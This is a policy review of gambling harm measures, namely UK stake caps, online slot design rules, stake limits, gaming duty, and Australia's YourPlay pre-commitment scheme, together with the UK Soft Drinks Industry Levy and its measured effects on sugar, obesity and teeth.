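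That makes about 2,100 closures in three years, nearly half the industry's forecast and far more than Zarb-Cousin's early count. The cap cannot be responsible for all of them, because shop numbers were already declining and the pandemic kept shops shut for months. Some of the shops may have existed because of the terminals. Zarb-Cousin says bookmakers had opened several branches on the same street to get around the limit of four machines per shop, and a branch like that had little purpose once the machines stopped making money.

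Two bookmakers tried to keep offering high-stakes roulette by using the rules for betting on virtual events, which had no £2 limit. SBC News' *Winning Post* (2019) called this "a very predictable opening chapter". On the day the cap began, Betfred launched Virtual Cycling, in which two animated cyclists raced around a track marked with the numbers 1 to 36. According to CARE (2019), a Christian campaign group, customers could bet on a number, a colour, or odd or even, as in roulette, but they placed the bet on paper at the counter. Paddy Power launched a similar game called Pick 'n' 36.

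Betfred accepted stakes of up to £500 every two minutes and Paddy Power up to £100 every three, according to the Christian Institute's *Gambling firms pull 'back-door' FOBTs following backlash*. A customer could therefore stake £2,000 an hour at Paddy Power and £15,000 at Betfred, close to the £18,000 possible on the old terminals.

The Gambling Commission had both games withdrawn within two days. In *Following a warning from the regulator two major high street bookmakers* (2019), it said it would also investigate other products that were "not within the spirit and intention of the new rules", and might investigate the senior staff responsible. It had already written to bookmakers warning them not to evade the cap, and it warned a third company that was about to launch its own game. The regulator could act this fast because it licenses every bookmaker and doesn't have to prove in court that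 such a game is a gambling machine.

### Slower spins and no fanfare for losses

By this time people were losing far more on online slot games than on terminals, and few legal rules covered how those games worked. In October 2021 the Gambling Commission set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin. It banned autoplay, which keeps placing bets without the player pressing anything, and "slam stops", which let players cut a spin short. Games may no longer use winning sounds or images when the prize is no bigger than the stake, and they must display how much time and money the player has spent in the session.

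The ban on celebrating losses has the most direct laboratory support, from experiments on losses disguised as wins. Autoplay and very fast spins increase the number of plays per hour, and therefore the expected hourly loss, which is part of the case for limiting them.

The main evidence on stakes comes from a trial in Sydney. Blaszczynski, Sharpe and Walker (2001) put modified gambling machines into ordinary venues, some with the maximum stake reduced from 10 Australian dollars to 1. According to DCMS's summary, problem gamblers played for less time and spent less money on the low-stake machines, while other players enjoyed themselves only slightly less. A 2005 paper by some of the same researchers also found fewer bets and smaller losses per session. These studies improve on most laboratory work because people gambled their own money in their usual surroundings. But a player who got bored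 with a modified machine could move to a normal one nearby, and neither study controlled well for that. A trial like this can show that a $1 machine is less absorbing than a $10 machine, but not how much less people would gamble if every machine had the lower limit.

In a laboratory study that may explain the effect, Parke and colleagues (2014) had volunteers play simulated roulette and found signs that higher stakes worsened their decisions. If so, a large bet makes the player worse at deciding when to stop, as well as speeding up losses.

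The British companies adopted many of the online design rules in September 2020, a year before they became compulsory. Their trade association reported that the number of spins faster than three seconds fell by 92% and the average loss per player fell by 35%. But the average spin slowed only from 6.3 to 7.1 seconds, because a 2.5-second minimum affects only the fastest play. The figures also didn't show what would have happened without the changes, so DCMS did not treat them as evidence about problem gambling.

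In June 2023 the regulator, the Gambling Commission, published its own evaluation, *Assessment of online games design changes*. The evaluation compared data from a sample of companies for the six months before and the six months after October 2021.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Accounts losing over £200 a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
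| Accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Spins with a stake over £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |

The Commission concluded that play had become less intense, and every percentage in the table improved. But people played more sessions, so the number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%. The falls in heavy monthly losses were tiny. The most encouraging result comes from a survey, in which the share of recent slot players who said they had at least sometimes spent more than they could afford fell from 56% to 48%, though this depends on what people remembered and chose to report.

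Some feared side effects did not appear. Players did not raise their stakes to make up for slower spins, and fewer of them reported playing several slot games at once. The Commission found no sizeable shift to other products and no sign that developers were designing around the rules. But players were no better at keeping to the length of time they had planned, and the new display did not change their awareness of what they had spent, which was already high.

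The comparison probably understates the rules' effect, because many companies had already changed their games when the "before" period began. Other influences make the effect look larger. Some companies had introduced their own stake limits and were contacting more customers about risky play, as the Gambling Commission acknowledges, and the pandemic was still affecting people's habits. The Commission couldn't assess the effect on problem gambling because the national health survey had changed its method between 2018 and 2021, and the Commission's own surveys included too few problem gamblers to examine separately.

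### Stake limits online

The design rules left online stakes unlimited. DCMS based its case for a limit on data that companies provided in April 2021, when their monitoring software rated 2.4% of slot players as medium or high risk. These players placed 37.4% of all bets over £10. But 87% of the bets from high-risk accounts were below £2, so a limit of £2 or more would not affect most of their spins. Counting spins understates the importance of large bets, since one £20 bet stakes as much as twenty £1 bets. Even so, the Society for the Study of Addiction had reason to call a £2 limit for everyone "at best a small step", because it does not help someone who loses too much at £1 a spin.

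Flutter, which owns several large betting brands, had already introduced a £10 maximum stake in 2021 because its data suggested that risk rose sharply from that point. Only 4% of its slot customers had been staking £10 or more. Many of them moved to stakes between £5 and £10 and may have made more spins to compensate, much as roulette players had done under the £50 rule. Flutter estimated that it lost about a quarter of the revenue from bets over £10, as customers went to other licensed companies or to illegal sites. A legal limit on all licensed companies at least prevents customers from switching between them to place larger bets.

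A £5 stake limit for all adults took effect on 9 April 2025, and a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 followed on 21 May (Wiggin's *Gambling White Paper* gives the timetable). The government gave younger adults a lower limit because they have higher rates of problem gambling and may still be developing impulse control. Online companies can enforce different limits by age because every player has a verified account, whereas customers used the betting terminals anonymously.

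Revenue from online slots has risen since the limits took effect. Focus Gaming News' *New UK data shows record online slots yield* reported that companies earned a record £747 million from them between July and September 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026 revenue was £773 million, up 12% on the last quarter before the limits, and the number of spins had risen by 7% to 25.1 billion. Slot revenue had grown by about 11% a year between 2016 and 2022, so the limits have not visibly slowed its long-term growth.

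The Gambling Commission also reports that the average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82 and that the number of sessions longer than an hour fell by 12%. During the year, however, several companies changed how they measure the length of a session, which may explain these falls. If a company starts to count one long visit as two short ones, it will report fewer long sessions and a lower average loss per session even if nobody plays differently.

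Losses per spin and per account avoid that problem. Dividing revenue by spins gives an average loss of about 3.1 pence a spin, up from 2.9 pence the year before. Revenue per active account rose by nearly 6%. If the limits had cut spending substantially, we would expect both figures to fall. The limits may still have protected a small number of people who used to bet £20 or £50 a spin, because even a large change among so few would barely affect the averages. Finding out would require data on how losses are distributed, especially among the top 1% of accounts, which supplied over 40% of slot revenue before the limits.

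That answer may come from the research organization NatCen, which is evaluating the limits and expects early findings by the end of 2026, according to the Gambling Commission. The government has promised a review within five years, though RPC's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024) notes that the law doesn't require one. The Commission has stopped publishing the quarterly dataset that these figures come from.

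### A higher tax on online games

On 1 April 2026 the duty on online casino and slot games rose from 21% to 40% of revenue (Mason, 2026, *Britain's 40% Gaming Duty Is Shifting Online Gambling's Margin*). The company pays the duty out of its winnings, so players don't see a higher price, whereas smokers do when tobacco duty rises. A company now keeps 60 pence of each pound a customer loses, down from 79 pence. It can accept a lower profit, spend less on bonuses and advertising, or increase the house edge. To keep the same amount after tax from the same stakes, it would have to raise a 5% edge to about 6.6%, which would make an hour's play almost a third more expensive. Some players would then play less, but those who find it hard to stop might lose more.

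Early receipts suggest that players haven't cut back. The duty brought in £590 million in July 2026, the first month to reflect the new rate, up 108% from July 2025 (Tupikova, 2026, *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July*). The higher rate alone would have raised receipts by about 90%, so players' taxed losses must have grown by around 9%. But the timing of payments can distort one month's receipts. The limits and the tax also now overlap, which will make NatCen's work harder.

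The companies have responded by cutting jobs and closing shops, and the largest expect to gain customers from weaker rivals (Goldsmith, 2026, *How has the UK operator landscape changed since the RGD hike*). Adult gaming centres, which offer B3 slot machines on the high street, have thrived as betting shops closed (Bjoerck, 2026, *Last orders for Britain's arcades?*). The October 2026 Budget raised the tax on higher-stakes machines from 20% to 25% of revenue but spared pubs and seaside arcades (Evans, 2026, *UK gaming operators dodge feared 40% tax shock*). Taxing machines by stake gives their owners a reason to install ones with lower limits, but a difference of five percentage points may be too small to make up for the bets they would lose.

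## Limits that gamblers set themselves, and warning messages

Norway's loss limits and Britain's stake limits apply to all players, whether or not they want them. A milder approach lets players set their own limits, or shows them a message and lets them decide what to do. Gambling researchers call it pre-commitment when a player sets a limit before starting, while still thinking clearly. These tools don't restrict people who don't want them, so they are easier to introduce than a cap. Some of the new laws on companion chatbots rely on a similar tool, a reminder to take a break.

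### A card that almost nobody used

In December 2015 the Australian state of Victoria introduced a pre-commitment scheme, YourPlay, on all its gambling machines. Venues had to offer it, but players did not have to use it. Players who took part put a card into the machine and entered a PIN. The card recorded their time and losses, and they could set a limit on either. The law set no maximum for these limits. Warnings appeared at 75% and 90% of the limit. At the limit the machine paused, and the player could stop or continue indefinitely.

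*Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019), commissioned by the state government, found that the technical side had gone very well, with equipment installed at all 503 venues by launch day. But in 2017/18 players used a YourPlay card for only 0.01% of the money they staked on machines in hotels and clubs. Voluntary schemes elsewhere had reached 0.8%, 1.2% and 13%, and the evaluators thought 1% to 5% should have been achievable. About a third of hotels and clubs recorded no play with a card.

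The Melbourne casino was a striking exception, as the evaluation's figures for 2018 show.

| Play with a YourPlay card, 2018 | Melbourne casino | Hotels and clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 2.2 million | 55,000 |
| Money staked | A$2.29 billion | A$3.5 million |
| Money lost | A$194 million | A$0.35 million |

The YourPlay card was meant to reduce harm, but casino customers had another reason to use it. The card could switch some of the casino's machines to an "unrestricted" mode, without the usual limits on bet size and speed of play or the ban on autoplay. This worked only if players had set limits of their own and not yet exceeded them. Anyone who wanted to bet faster and higher therefore needed a limit, preferably one they would never reach. In January 2019 the median daily loss limit on YourPlay cards was A$50,000 and the most common was A$1 million.

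Hotels and clubs often made it hard for customers to set a limit. Researchers posing as customers tried to sign up for YourPlay on 157 visits. On only 24 did they leave with a working card and the limit they had asked for. On another 14 they got a working card with the wrong limit or none, on 31 a card that did not work, on 30 only a loyalty card, and on 58 no card. Staff made at least one negative comment about YourPlay on 46 visits and actively discouraged the researcher on ten. The law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone joining a loyalty scheme for machine players, but they did so only 31% of the time.

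Whetton and colleagues leave open whether this neglect was deliberate. Either way, a venue that earns money from losses has little reason to promote a tool for reducing them, and the tiny share of play on YourPlay cards is partly a result of how badly venues offered it. Better service would not have persuaded everyone to use the cards. In a telephone survey, most people who had heard of YourPlay but did not use it said that they rarely gambled or did not need it. Venue staff also reported that some customers feared the government would track their gambling.

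Of the people who used the card, between 24% and 29% said it made it easier to keep to their limits, and a similar share said they were more aware of what they spent. People who had used the card more often also lost less per session, except for those with a very high number of sessions. The users were volunteers and there was no comparison group, so some might have cut down without the card.

YourPlay cost A$57.1 million over its first five financial years. Whetton and colleagues split this between the scheme's two aims and calculated a cost of A$1,163 for each gambler whose harm fell at all and A$3,943 for each who became better informed. Most of the money went on systems that would have cost much the same with a hundred times as many users. *Evaluation of YourPlay* (2020) recommended penalties for venues that broke the rules, and automatic enrolment of loyalty-scheme members unless they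 declined. The minister accepted all 23 recommendations in February 2020, according to its library entry.

### Australia's attempts to make limits compulsory

A federal plan to make pre-commitment binding on machines across Australia, first proposed in 2010, had failed by 2012. The states have since moved slowly, mostly toward leaving the choice to players.

Victoria has gone furthest, but only at the casino. After a royal commission into the casino's operator, Crown, the state made both the card and a limit compulsory on its machines from 14 December 2023, according to *Setting limits with YourPlay*, a page from the state gambling regulator (VGCCC). Losses at Crown then fell, according to The Eastern Melburnian's *No limit, no dice*, although the regulator also reprimanded the company for letting people play without meeting the new requirements. The fall is encouraging but hard to interpret,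 because customers who dislike the card can play at a pub that doesn't require one, and machine losses across Victoria have kept rising.

The government promised in 2023 to extend compulsory limits to hotels and clubs. But in the trial it announced for 43 venues from September to November 2025, players needed a card, while setting a limit was optional (Premier of Victoria, *New Trial To Help Prevent Gambling Harm*, 2025). Katherine Copsey, a member of the state's upper house, passed on warnings that the trial would produce "limited or even useless data" about limits (Parliament of Victoria, *Poker machines*, 2025). Monash, one of the three council areas chosen, refused to support the trial for the same reason (Monash Council, *Media response Victorian Government pokies trial II*, 2025).

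The critics had a point, because researchers can't use a compulsory card without a compulsory limit to learn what happens when everyone has a limit, which was the part of the promise that mattered for harm. The card can still help against money laundering, and it gives researchers much better data on how people play. In October 2026, a month before the state election, 13 councils were still asking candidates for the limits promised in 2023. Victorians had just lost a record A$3.318 billion on the machines in a year, according to the Alliance for Gambling Reform's *Victorians lost a record $3.318 billion on pokies* (2026).

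New South Wales decided in 2026 to keep accounts voluntary. Many of its machines depend on old technology, so the government will spend two years upgrading the central monitoring system, after which venues may choose to offer account-based play (Inside State Government's *New gaming reforms to cash in on facial recognition*). The minister said there was no plan to make it compulsory any time soon, Shepparton News reported. Stu Cameron, who had served on the government's reform panel, objected that the people most at risk "should not have to opt in to being protected" (Wesley Mission's *Gambling reform cannot be voluntary if NSW is serious about preventing harm*).

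In January 2026 Tasmania's treasurer announced different measures, including cash machines with facial recognition and a daily withdrawal limit, and said the government would "continue to monitor progress interstate" on the card, according to Tasmanian Times' *Govt Fudges Pokies Reform As Deloitte Report Urges Change* (2026). Other states have made little progress. The next test may come in the small Australian Capital Territory, around Canberra, where a bill introduced in October 2026 would require every machine player to have a verified account and set a loss limit (Tupikova, 2026, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*).

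### Asking people to set a limit

Online companies don't need card readers, and they can ask every customer about limits whenever they choose. A randomized trial at a gambling company in Åland, a self-governing part of Finland, compared different times for asking. Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2022), in *Gamblers' use of measures to prevent gambling problems and reduce harm*, summarize the results for new customers who played online slots. Of those prompted to set a deposit limit at registration, 45.0% set one. The share was 38.8% among those prompted just before their first deposit, 21.9% among those prompted just after it, and 6.5% among those who got no prompt.

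A well-timed question can make people about seven times as likely to set a limit. Many gamblers evidently have no strong objection to limits but never look for the setting. Asking early works better, perhaps because the customer hasn't yet started to enjoy the game. But these percentages measure how many customers set a limit, not how much they lose, so a customer who sets a limit of €10,000 a month counts the same as one who sets €50.

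Even a compulsory limit can be too high to affect most gamblers. In 2005 the betting company bwin required every customer to have a deposit limit, and allowed at most €1,000 a day or €5,000 a month. *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) notes that only 0.3% of some 47,000 sports bettors ever tried to exceed their limit. This is weak evidence of discipline, because 95% of the customers never deposited more than €1,050 in a month, far below the €5,000 maximum.

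Most people don't use tools for limiting their gambling unless they are prompted or required to. Engebø and colleagues cite a study of 39,853 Australian betting accounts in which 83% used none of the tools and 15.8% had a deposit limit. In their own 2019 survey of 5,878 Norwegian gamblers, 23.2% said they had set limits they could afford. Only 5.5% had ever taken a temporary break from a game, and 3.4% had set a time limit.

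The Norwegian survey also found that moderate-risk and problem gamblers were more likely than others to have used each of the eight measures it covered, from loss limits to helplines. This complicates the common claim that people in trouble avoid such tools. However, the survey asked whether people had ever used a measure, so it would count someone who set a limit only after running up serious debts. In Victoria, 34% of gamblers at moderate or high risk had heard of YourPlay, compared with 41% of those at no risk. It seems that many people with gambling problems do try to restrain themselves, but often late, and the tools don't keep them from getting into trouble in the first place.

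### Messages during play

On-screen messages require even less effort from the player than limits do. In small laboratory studies, they work well. Auer and colleagues describe a study of 72 participants in which a pop-up reminder and an animated video each helped people stay within the spending limits they had set. But people in a laboratory have not spent several hours losing their own money, so they may respond differently from gamblers who have.

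Warning messages have much smaller effects on real gambling sites. One site began showing a message to anyone who had played 1,000 slot games in a row, which would take more than 40 minutes at Britain's current maximum speed. Before the change, five players stopped at that point in roughly 10,000 sessions that reached it. Afterwards, 45 did, but more than 99% still carried on. A later version added a comparison with other players and a prompt to reflect on one's own play, which raised the share who stopped from 0.67% to 1.39%.

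Information about a player's own losses may do more than a general warning. In an experiment at Norsk Tipping, groups that got personal feedback on their gambling later gambled less than a group that got none. Adding a comparison with other people made no significant difference. In Ontario, people who learned that they had lost more than they thought lost less over the next three months. But some of them had probably just had an unusually bad quarter and would have lost less in the next one anyway.

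In their own study, Auer and colleagues examined a reminder that Norsk Tipping sends customers when they have lost 80% of the monthly limit they set themselves. Between January and March 2017, 7,884 of the 54,002 customers in the study got at least one. The researchers matched them with customers of the same sex and similar age who played the same kinds of game and had spent about the same, but had not received a reminder. They then compared how each person's gambling had changed by May to July.

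They measured theoretical loss, or expected loss, which removes most of the effect of luck. In 64% of the comparisons, the reminded customer's theoretical loss grew less, or fell more, than that of the matched customers. On average, it rose by about 10% among reminded customers and about 55% among matched customers.

These results probably overstate the message's effect. Two people who spent the same amount could be in different groups because one had chosen a lower limit and so reached 80% of it. Norsk Tipping enforces the limits, so that person also had less room to increase their gambling later. The lower limit, or the caution that led them to choose it, could therefore have caused much of the difference between the groups even without a message.

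The 64% is also hard to interpret because gambling losses are very uneven. Auer and colleagues compared each reminded customer with the average of about 17 others, and assumed that if the message had no effect, the reminded customer would come out lower half the time. But if nine out of ten matched customers spend the same as before and the tenth spends eleven times as much, their average doubles, and a reminded customer whose spending rises by half counts as a success. With data like these, the success rate could easily exceed 50% even if the message did nothing.

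The heaviest gamblers show the least sign of an effect. Among the tenth of reminded customers with the largest losses, the figure was 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The company's software rated nearly a quarter of this group as at high risk of problem gambling, and 38% had raised their limit at least once during the three months, compared with 15% of the tenth with the smallest losses. The comparison leaves out many of the biggest spenders, because the researchers could find no match for 40% of the people who got a reminder. All those who got a reminder had staked an average of 36,913 kroner in three months, while those with a match had staked an average of only 6,035.

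### Why a voluntary limit loses force

A voluntary limit works only if gamblers set one, make it low enough to reach, stop when they reach it, and don't then get around it. Imagine 100 people who regularly lose more than they can afford. A good prompt persuades 45 of them to set a limit, as in Åland. Suppose half of those choose a limit low enough to reach, and half of the people who reach it stop instead of pressing "continue". About 11 people would then have stopped at their limit. If three of them open an account with another company, or put cash into a machine without using their card, the limit has restrained eight of the original 100.

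All of these numbers except the 45 are invented, and the true ones may be better or worse. But even moderate losses at each step add up to a large loss, and the people who most want to keep playing are the most likely to drop out each time. They have reason to pick a high limit, and they may be deep in the machine zone by the time the warning appears.

Some of these gaps can be closed while still letting players choose their own limits. Norsk Tipping lets customers lower a limit immediately but makes them wait until the next month to raise it, so a decision to raise it during a losing streak has no effect that night. With YourPlay, by contrast, setting a limit took effort, but players could reverse it with one press of a button. A single account for all venues, like Norsk Tipping's, would also apply the same limit at every venue.

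Defenders of voluntary tools can fairly reply that a small benefit is worth having when it costs little and restricts nobody, including people who enjoy gambling and can afford to lose A$500 in an evening. In an Austrian study that Auer and colleagues summarize, heavy gamblers who chose to set limits cut back compared with similar players who did not, although people who set a limit are often already trying to gamble less. Venue staff in Victoria liked having something less "extreme" than a complete ban to suggest to a worried customer. A pop-up message also costs almost nothing once the software exists, unlike card readers on thousands of machines.

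That is a good reason to offer these tools, but not to rely on them. Their main drawback may be political, since they could take the place of more effective rules. Managers of Victoria's hotels and clubs told the evaluators that they supported YourPlay partly because it might protect them from compulsory limits or an A$1 maximum bet.

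## Taxes on sugary drinks

Unlike a voluntary gambling limit, Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy requires no decision from the consumer. The government announced it in March 2016 as part of a plan to reduce childhood obesity and began charging it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay an amount per litre that depends on the drink's sugar content. The table gives the rates from the British tax authority's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy statistics commentary 2026* (HMRC, 2026).

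| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre, April 2018 to March 2025 | Levy per litre since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 g | 0 | 0 |
| 5 g to under 8 g | 18p | 19.4p |
| 8 g or more | 24p | 25.9p |

Pure fruit juice, milk-based drinks and the products of very small companies are exempt.

### Why so many drinks have just under 5 grams

At the original rates, a company selling 10 million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams of sugar per 100 ml would have owed £2.4 million a year. Cutting the sugar to 8.1 grams would have saved it nothing, cutting to 7.9 grams would have saved £600,000, and cutting to 4.9 grams would have saved the whole £2.4 million. Any further cut would have saved no more tax. As long as the new recipe cost less than £2.4 million a year in ingredients and lost customers, the company would have been better off at 4.9 grams. It would also have had two years to make the change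 before it owed anything.

Many companies did this. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, tracked the drinks on sale on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019. Before the announcement, 51.7% of the drinks that the levy could apply to had more than 5 grams of sugar. By February 2019 the share was 15.4%, 33.8 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend. The share barely changed in the first 50 days after the announcement and fell fastest around the time the levy took effect.

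Juices and milk drinks exempt from the levy served as a control. The share of these with more than 5 grams of sugar also fell 7.9 percentage points below its trend. If the cause of that drop also affected the taxed drinks, the levy's own effect was closer to 26 points, which is still a very large change in three years.

The strongest evidence that the levy caused the reformulation is that many new recipes ended up just below its threshold of 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. In a 2026 analysis, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute in London, found that drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams rose from 2% of the litres people bought before the levy to 10% afterwards. Changing tastes or a health campaign might persuade a company to use less sugar, but neither would give it a reason to aim for 4.9 grams. The government had not expected so much reformulation. It forecast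 £520 million from the levy's first year and received £240 million, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025).

Very few drinks now fall in the band between 5 and 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml. HMRC reports that companies owed £323 million under the levy in 2024–25, 98% of it at the higher rate. At the rates then in force, that corresponds to about 1.3 billion litres of drinks with 8 grams or more and fewer than 50 million litres in the band below. The makers of some very sweet brands evidently preferred paying the levy to changing the taste.

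Companies that did pay the levy passed on only part of the cost. Scarborough and colleagues estimate that the price of branded drinks in the top band rose by 11.8p a litre, about half the levy, and that drinks below the threshold also became slightly more expensive. Branded packs stayed about the same size. Supermarkets shrank their own-brand drinks in the middle band by an average of 141 ml and raised the price by 69p a litre, far more than the levy. Their own-brand drinks in the top band became larger and cheaper per litre. Few own-brand drinks were left in either band, though, so a few products could account for these averages.

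### How much less sugar people bought

Counting the products on a website gives a lemonade that few people buy the same weight as a popular cola. Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households*, instead measured purchases, using records from about 22,000 households that scanned their shopping. They projected the trend from before the tax was announced and used purchases of toiletries to adjust for general changes in shopping. By March 2019 households were buying 8 grams (2.7%) less sugar a week in soft drinks than projected, but 2.6% more soft drink. There was no sign that they had switched to sweets or alcohol.

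The estimate is small mainly because sugar purchases were already falling. The average household bought about 120 grams of sugar a week in drinks that the levy could apply to in the two years before the announcement, and about 70 grams in the levy's first year. In the statistical model, the earlier trend accounts for most of that drop. But the trend might have slowed without the levy, and one of the study's projections for middle-band drinks fell below zero, which is impossible. The paper replaces a retracted 2021 version in which the researchers found a weighting error.

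With 2.4 people in the average household, 8 grams a week comes to about 2 calories per person per day. IFS instead cites an estimate of 18 calories, from a 2025 study by Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp, with about 80% of the reduction due to new recipes. The 18-calorie estimate looks high, because attributing the entire fall in sugar from soft drinks in the household records to the levy, ignoring the earlier trend, would give an effect of about 14 calories. The household records leave out drinks bought and consumed away from home, which may explain some of the gap between 2 and 18 calories. Most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about what would have happened without the levy.

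Drinks covered by the levy contain much less sugar than they used to, and the soft drinks industry has not shrunk. Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction* cites official figures showing that between 2015 and 2024 the volume of these drinks sold grew by 13.5% while the sugar in them fell by 39.8%.

Sweeteners replaced much of the sugar. Diet drinks rose from 62% to 74% of the litres people bought, according to the IFS. Rogers and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization advises against using artificial sweeteners to prevent chronic disease, and that researchers still need to measure how much more sweetener people now consume.

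### Children's weight and teeth

The levy was meant to reduce obesity, and one study suggests that it did for some children. English primary schools weigh and measure about a million pupils a year, at ages 4 to 5 and again at 10 to 11. Rogers, Cummins and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children*, compared obesity in November 2019 with the trend before the levy was announced. Among girls aged 10 to 11, obesity was 1.6 percentage points lower than projected, a relative reduction of 8%. The reduction was larger in deprived areas. These girls' obesity rate still rose, but more slowly than before. Boys of the same age and younger children of both sexes showed no overall change.

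*Estimated impact of the UK soft drinks industry levy* (Rogers, Conway and colleagues, 2023), by the same research group, examined children's hospital admissions for the removal of decayed teeth. By February 2020, admissions were 12.1% below the projection, or about 5,600 fewer a year. The drop was 28.6% among children under 5 and 5.5% among those aged 5 to 9, with no significant change among older children.

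Neither health study had a control group, and both results depend on the date from which the researchers projected the trend.

| Outcome | Against the trend before the announcement (March 2016) | Against the trend before the levy took effect (April 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar in soft drinks bought per household | −2.7% | −4.3% |
| Obesity among girls aged 10 to 11 | −8.0% | No significant change |
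| Hospital tooth extractions, ages 0 to 18 | −12.1% | No overall change |

The researchers say the benefits began early because companies had changed most of their recipes before April 2018. But their own household study found that just before the levy took effect, households were buying 1.4% more sugar in soft drinks than the earlier trend predicted. A fall in sugar purchases can hardly explain health improvements that began while purchases were above their trend. Publicity about sugar, or something unrelated to the levy, might have changed what some families gave their children.

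The reported fall in obesity also seems too large for the fall in sugar. Rogers and colleagues cite a model from before the levy in which people consumed 7 to 38 grams less sugar a week and the number with obesity fell by 0.2% to 0.9%. The household study found a reduction of about 3 grams per person, which makes an 8% fall in obesity among girls hard to explain. It is also hard to explain why there was no fall among boys, who drank more sugary drinks to begin with. The result for teeth is more plausible because sugar damages them directly and young children's enamel is thin. But under-fives get a smaller share of their sugar from soft drinks than teenagers do, so they are a surprising group to benefit most. The levy very probably changed recipes and probably reduced the sugar people bought, but the evidence that it improved children's health is much weaker.

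### The voluntary programme

In 2016 the government also asked food companies to cut the sugar in biscuits, cakes, chocolate, breakfast cereals and other foods by 20% by 2020, but set no penalty for missing the target. The average sugar content of these foods in shops fell by 3.5%, according to the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022). It fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 13.5% in yogurts, but by only 0.9% in chocolate. The total sugar sold in these foods rose by 7.1%, partly because people ate more at home during the pandemic. Over the same period, the average sugar content of drinks subject to the levy fell by 46%.

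This comparison exaggerates the difference between the effects of a tax and a request. A sweetener can replace the sugar in lemonade fairly easily, but replacing it in a biscuit is harder because sugar also provides bulk and texture. Soft drinks were also becoming less sugary before the levy. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain by chemistry alone.

Milk-based drinks were exempt from the levy and had a voluntary target of cutting sugar by 20%, yet their average sugar content fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020. The government had already suggested that it might extend the levy to them. Companies may take a voluntary target more seriously when they expect a tax if they miss it, though one group of products isn't enough to prove that.

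### Mexico and the American cities

Most taxes on sugary drinks aim to raise the price in the shop. Mexico taxes drinks by volume, so a company that halves the sugar in a drink owes as much as before. The effect of such a tax depends on pass-through, the share of the tax that ends up in the retail price. In Mexico, pass-through was 100% and prices rose by about 14%, according to a review by Rogers and colleagues. In Britain, it was 31% for drinks in the top tax band.

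Mexicans bought fewer taxed drinks for at least two years, although purchases may have levelled off in the third. Two years after a price increase of 10%, the share of Mexican girls aged 10 to 18 who were overweight or obese was 1.3 percentage points lower, with no significant change among boys. This result resembles the British pattern and gives it some support, but Mexico had also introduced an 8% tax on high-calorie foods, so the drinks tax may not account for the whole decrease.

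Several American cities have also adopted taxes. *Changes in household purchasing of soft drinks* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of five large cities, which found that people bought 33% less of the taxed drinks two years later. In Britain the volume of top-band drinks fell by a similar 38% relative to its trend, but some of those drinks had moved to a lower band because their recipes changed.

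A city tax is easier to avoid than a national one. After Philadelphia began taxing sweetened drinks in 2017, shops just outside the city sold more of them. If a city's sales fell by 50 million litres and suburban sales rose by 10 million, the tax would have reduced purchases by 40 million litres, and an evaluation of the city alone would overstate its effect by a quarter. Philadelphia also taxes diet drinks, so manufacturers cannot avoid the tax by replacing sugar with sweetener.

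Taxes that shoppers notice are vulnerable to repeal. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, abolished its drinks tax in 2017 after a few months, following a campaign by shops and drinks companies. The British levy doesn't appear on receipts and doesn't apply to drinks that manufacturers have reformulated to avoid it, so opponents have fewer angry customers to recruit.

### Who pays

Critics usually object that these taxes fall hardest on the poor. At the price increase Scarborough and colleagues estimate, a British household that buys two litres a week of a branded drink in the top tax band pays about £12 more a year. That is a larger share of a low income, and poorer households also buy more sugary drinks on average.

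Supporters reply that poorer households also gain the most if they cut back. Rogers and colleagues found that by November 2019 households with incomes below £20,000 were buying 14.0% less sugar in soft drinks than their earlier trend predicted, while those with incomes above £50,000 were buying 3.4% more. Households with children were buying 13.7% less. However, the study also reports the poorest group buying about four times as much soft drink as the richest. That gap is suspiciously large for totals that include milk, and may point to a problem with how the researchers weighted the income groups.

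The reply doesn't hold everywhere. Better-off people reduced their purchases more than poorer people in Chile, Catalonia and Philadelphia, while the opposite happened in Mexico and Tonga. Where poorer people keep buying the same drinks at a higher price, they pay more without benefiting. This objection applies less to a levy that works mainly by getting manufacturers to change their recipes, since people can then get less sugar without paying more.

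But a new recipe also has a drawback for people who liked the old one. IFS points out that a levy applies equally to someone who drinks too much sugar and to someone who has an occasional lemonade and understands the risks. It only makes the second person worse off. This objection is weaker for children, who are less able to weigh a pleasant drink against their health years later.

### A lower threshold from 2028

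By 2025 the 5-gram threshold had achieved most of the sugar reduction it could, and many drinks were just below it. The UK government proposed lowering the threshold to 4 grams from April 2027. Manufacturers accused ministers of "moving the goalposts" and argued that customers would reject a further cut in sugar. In November 2025 the government settled on 4.5 grams and postponed the start to 1 January 2028. On the same date it will end the exemption for milk-based and plant-based drinks with added sugar, with an allowance for the sugar naturally present in milk. It also promised no further changes during the current Parliament.

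Ministers had considered a new top band for drinks with 10 grams or more, but dropped the idea before the consultation. Bandy and Scarborough call this a missed opportunity that lets the sweetest brands "off the hook".

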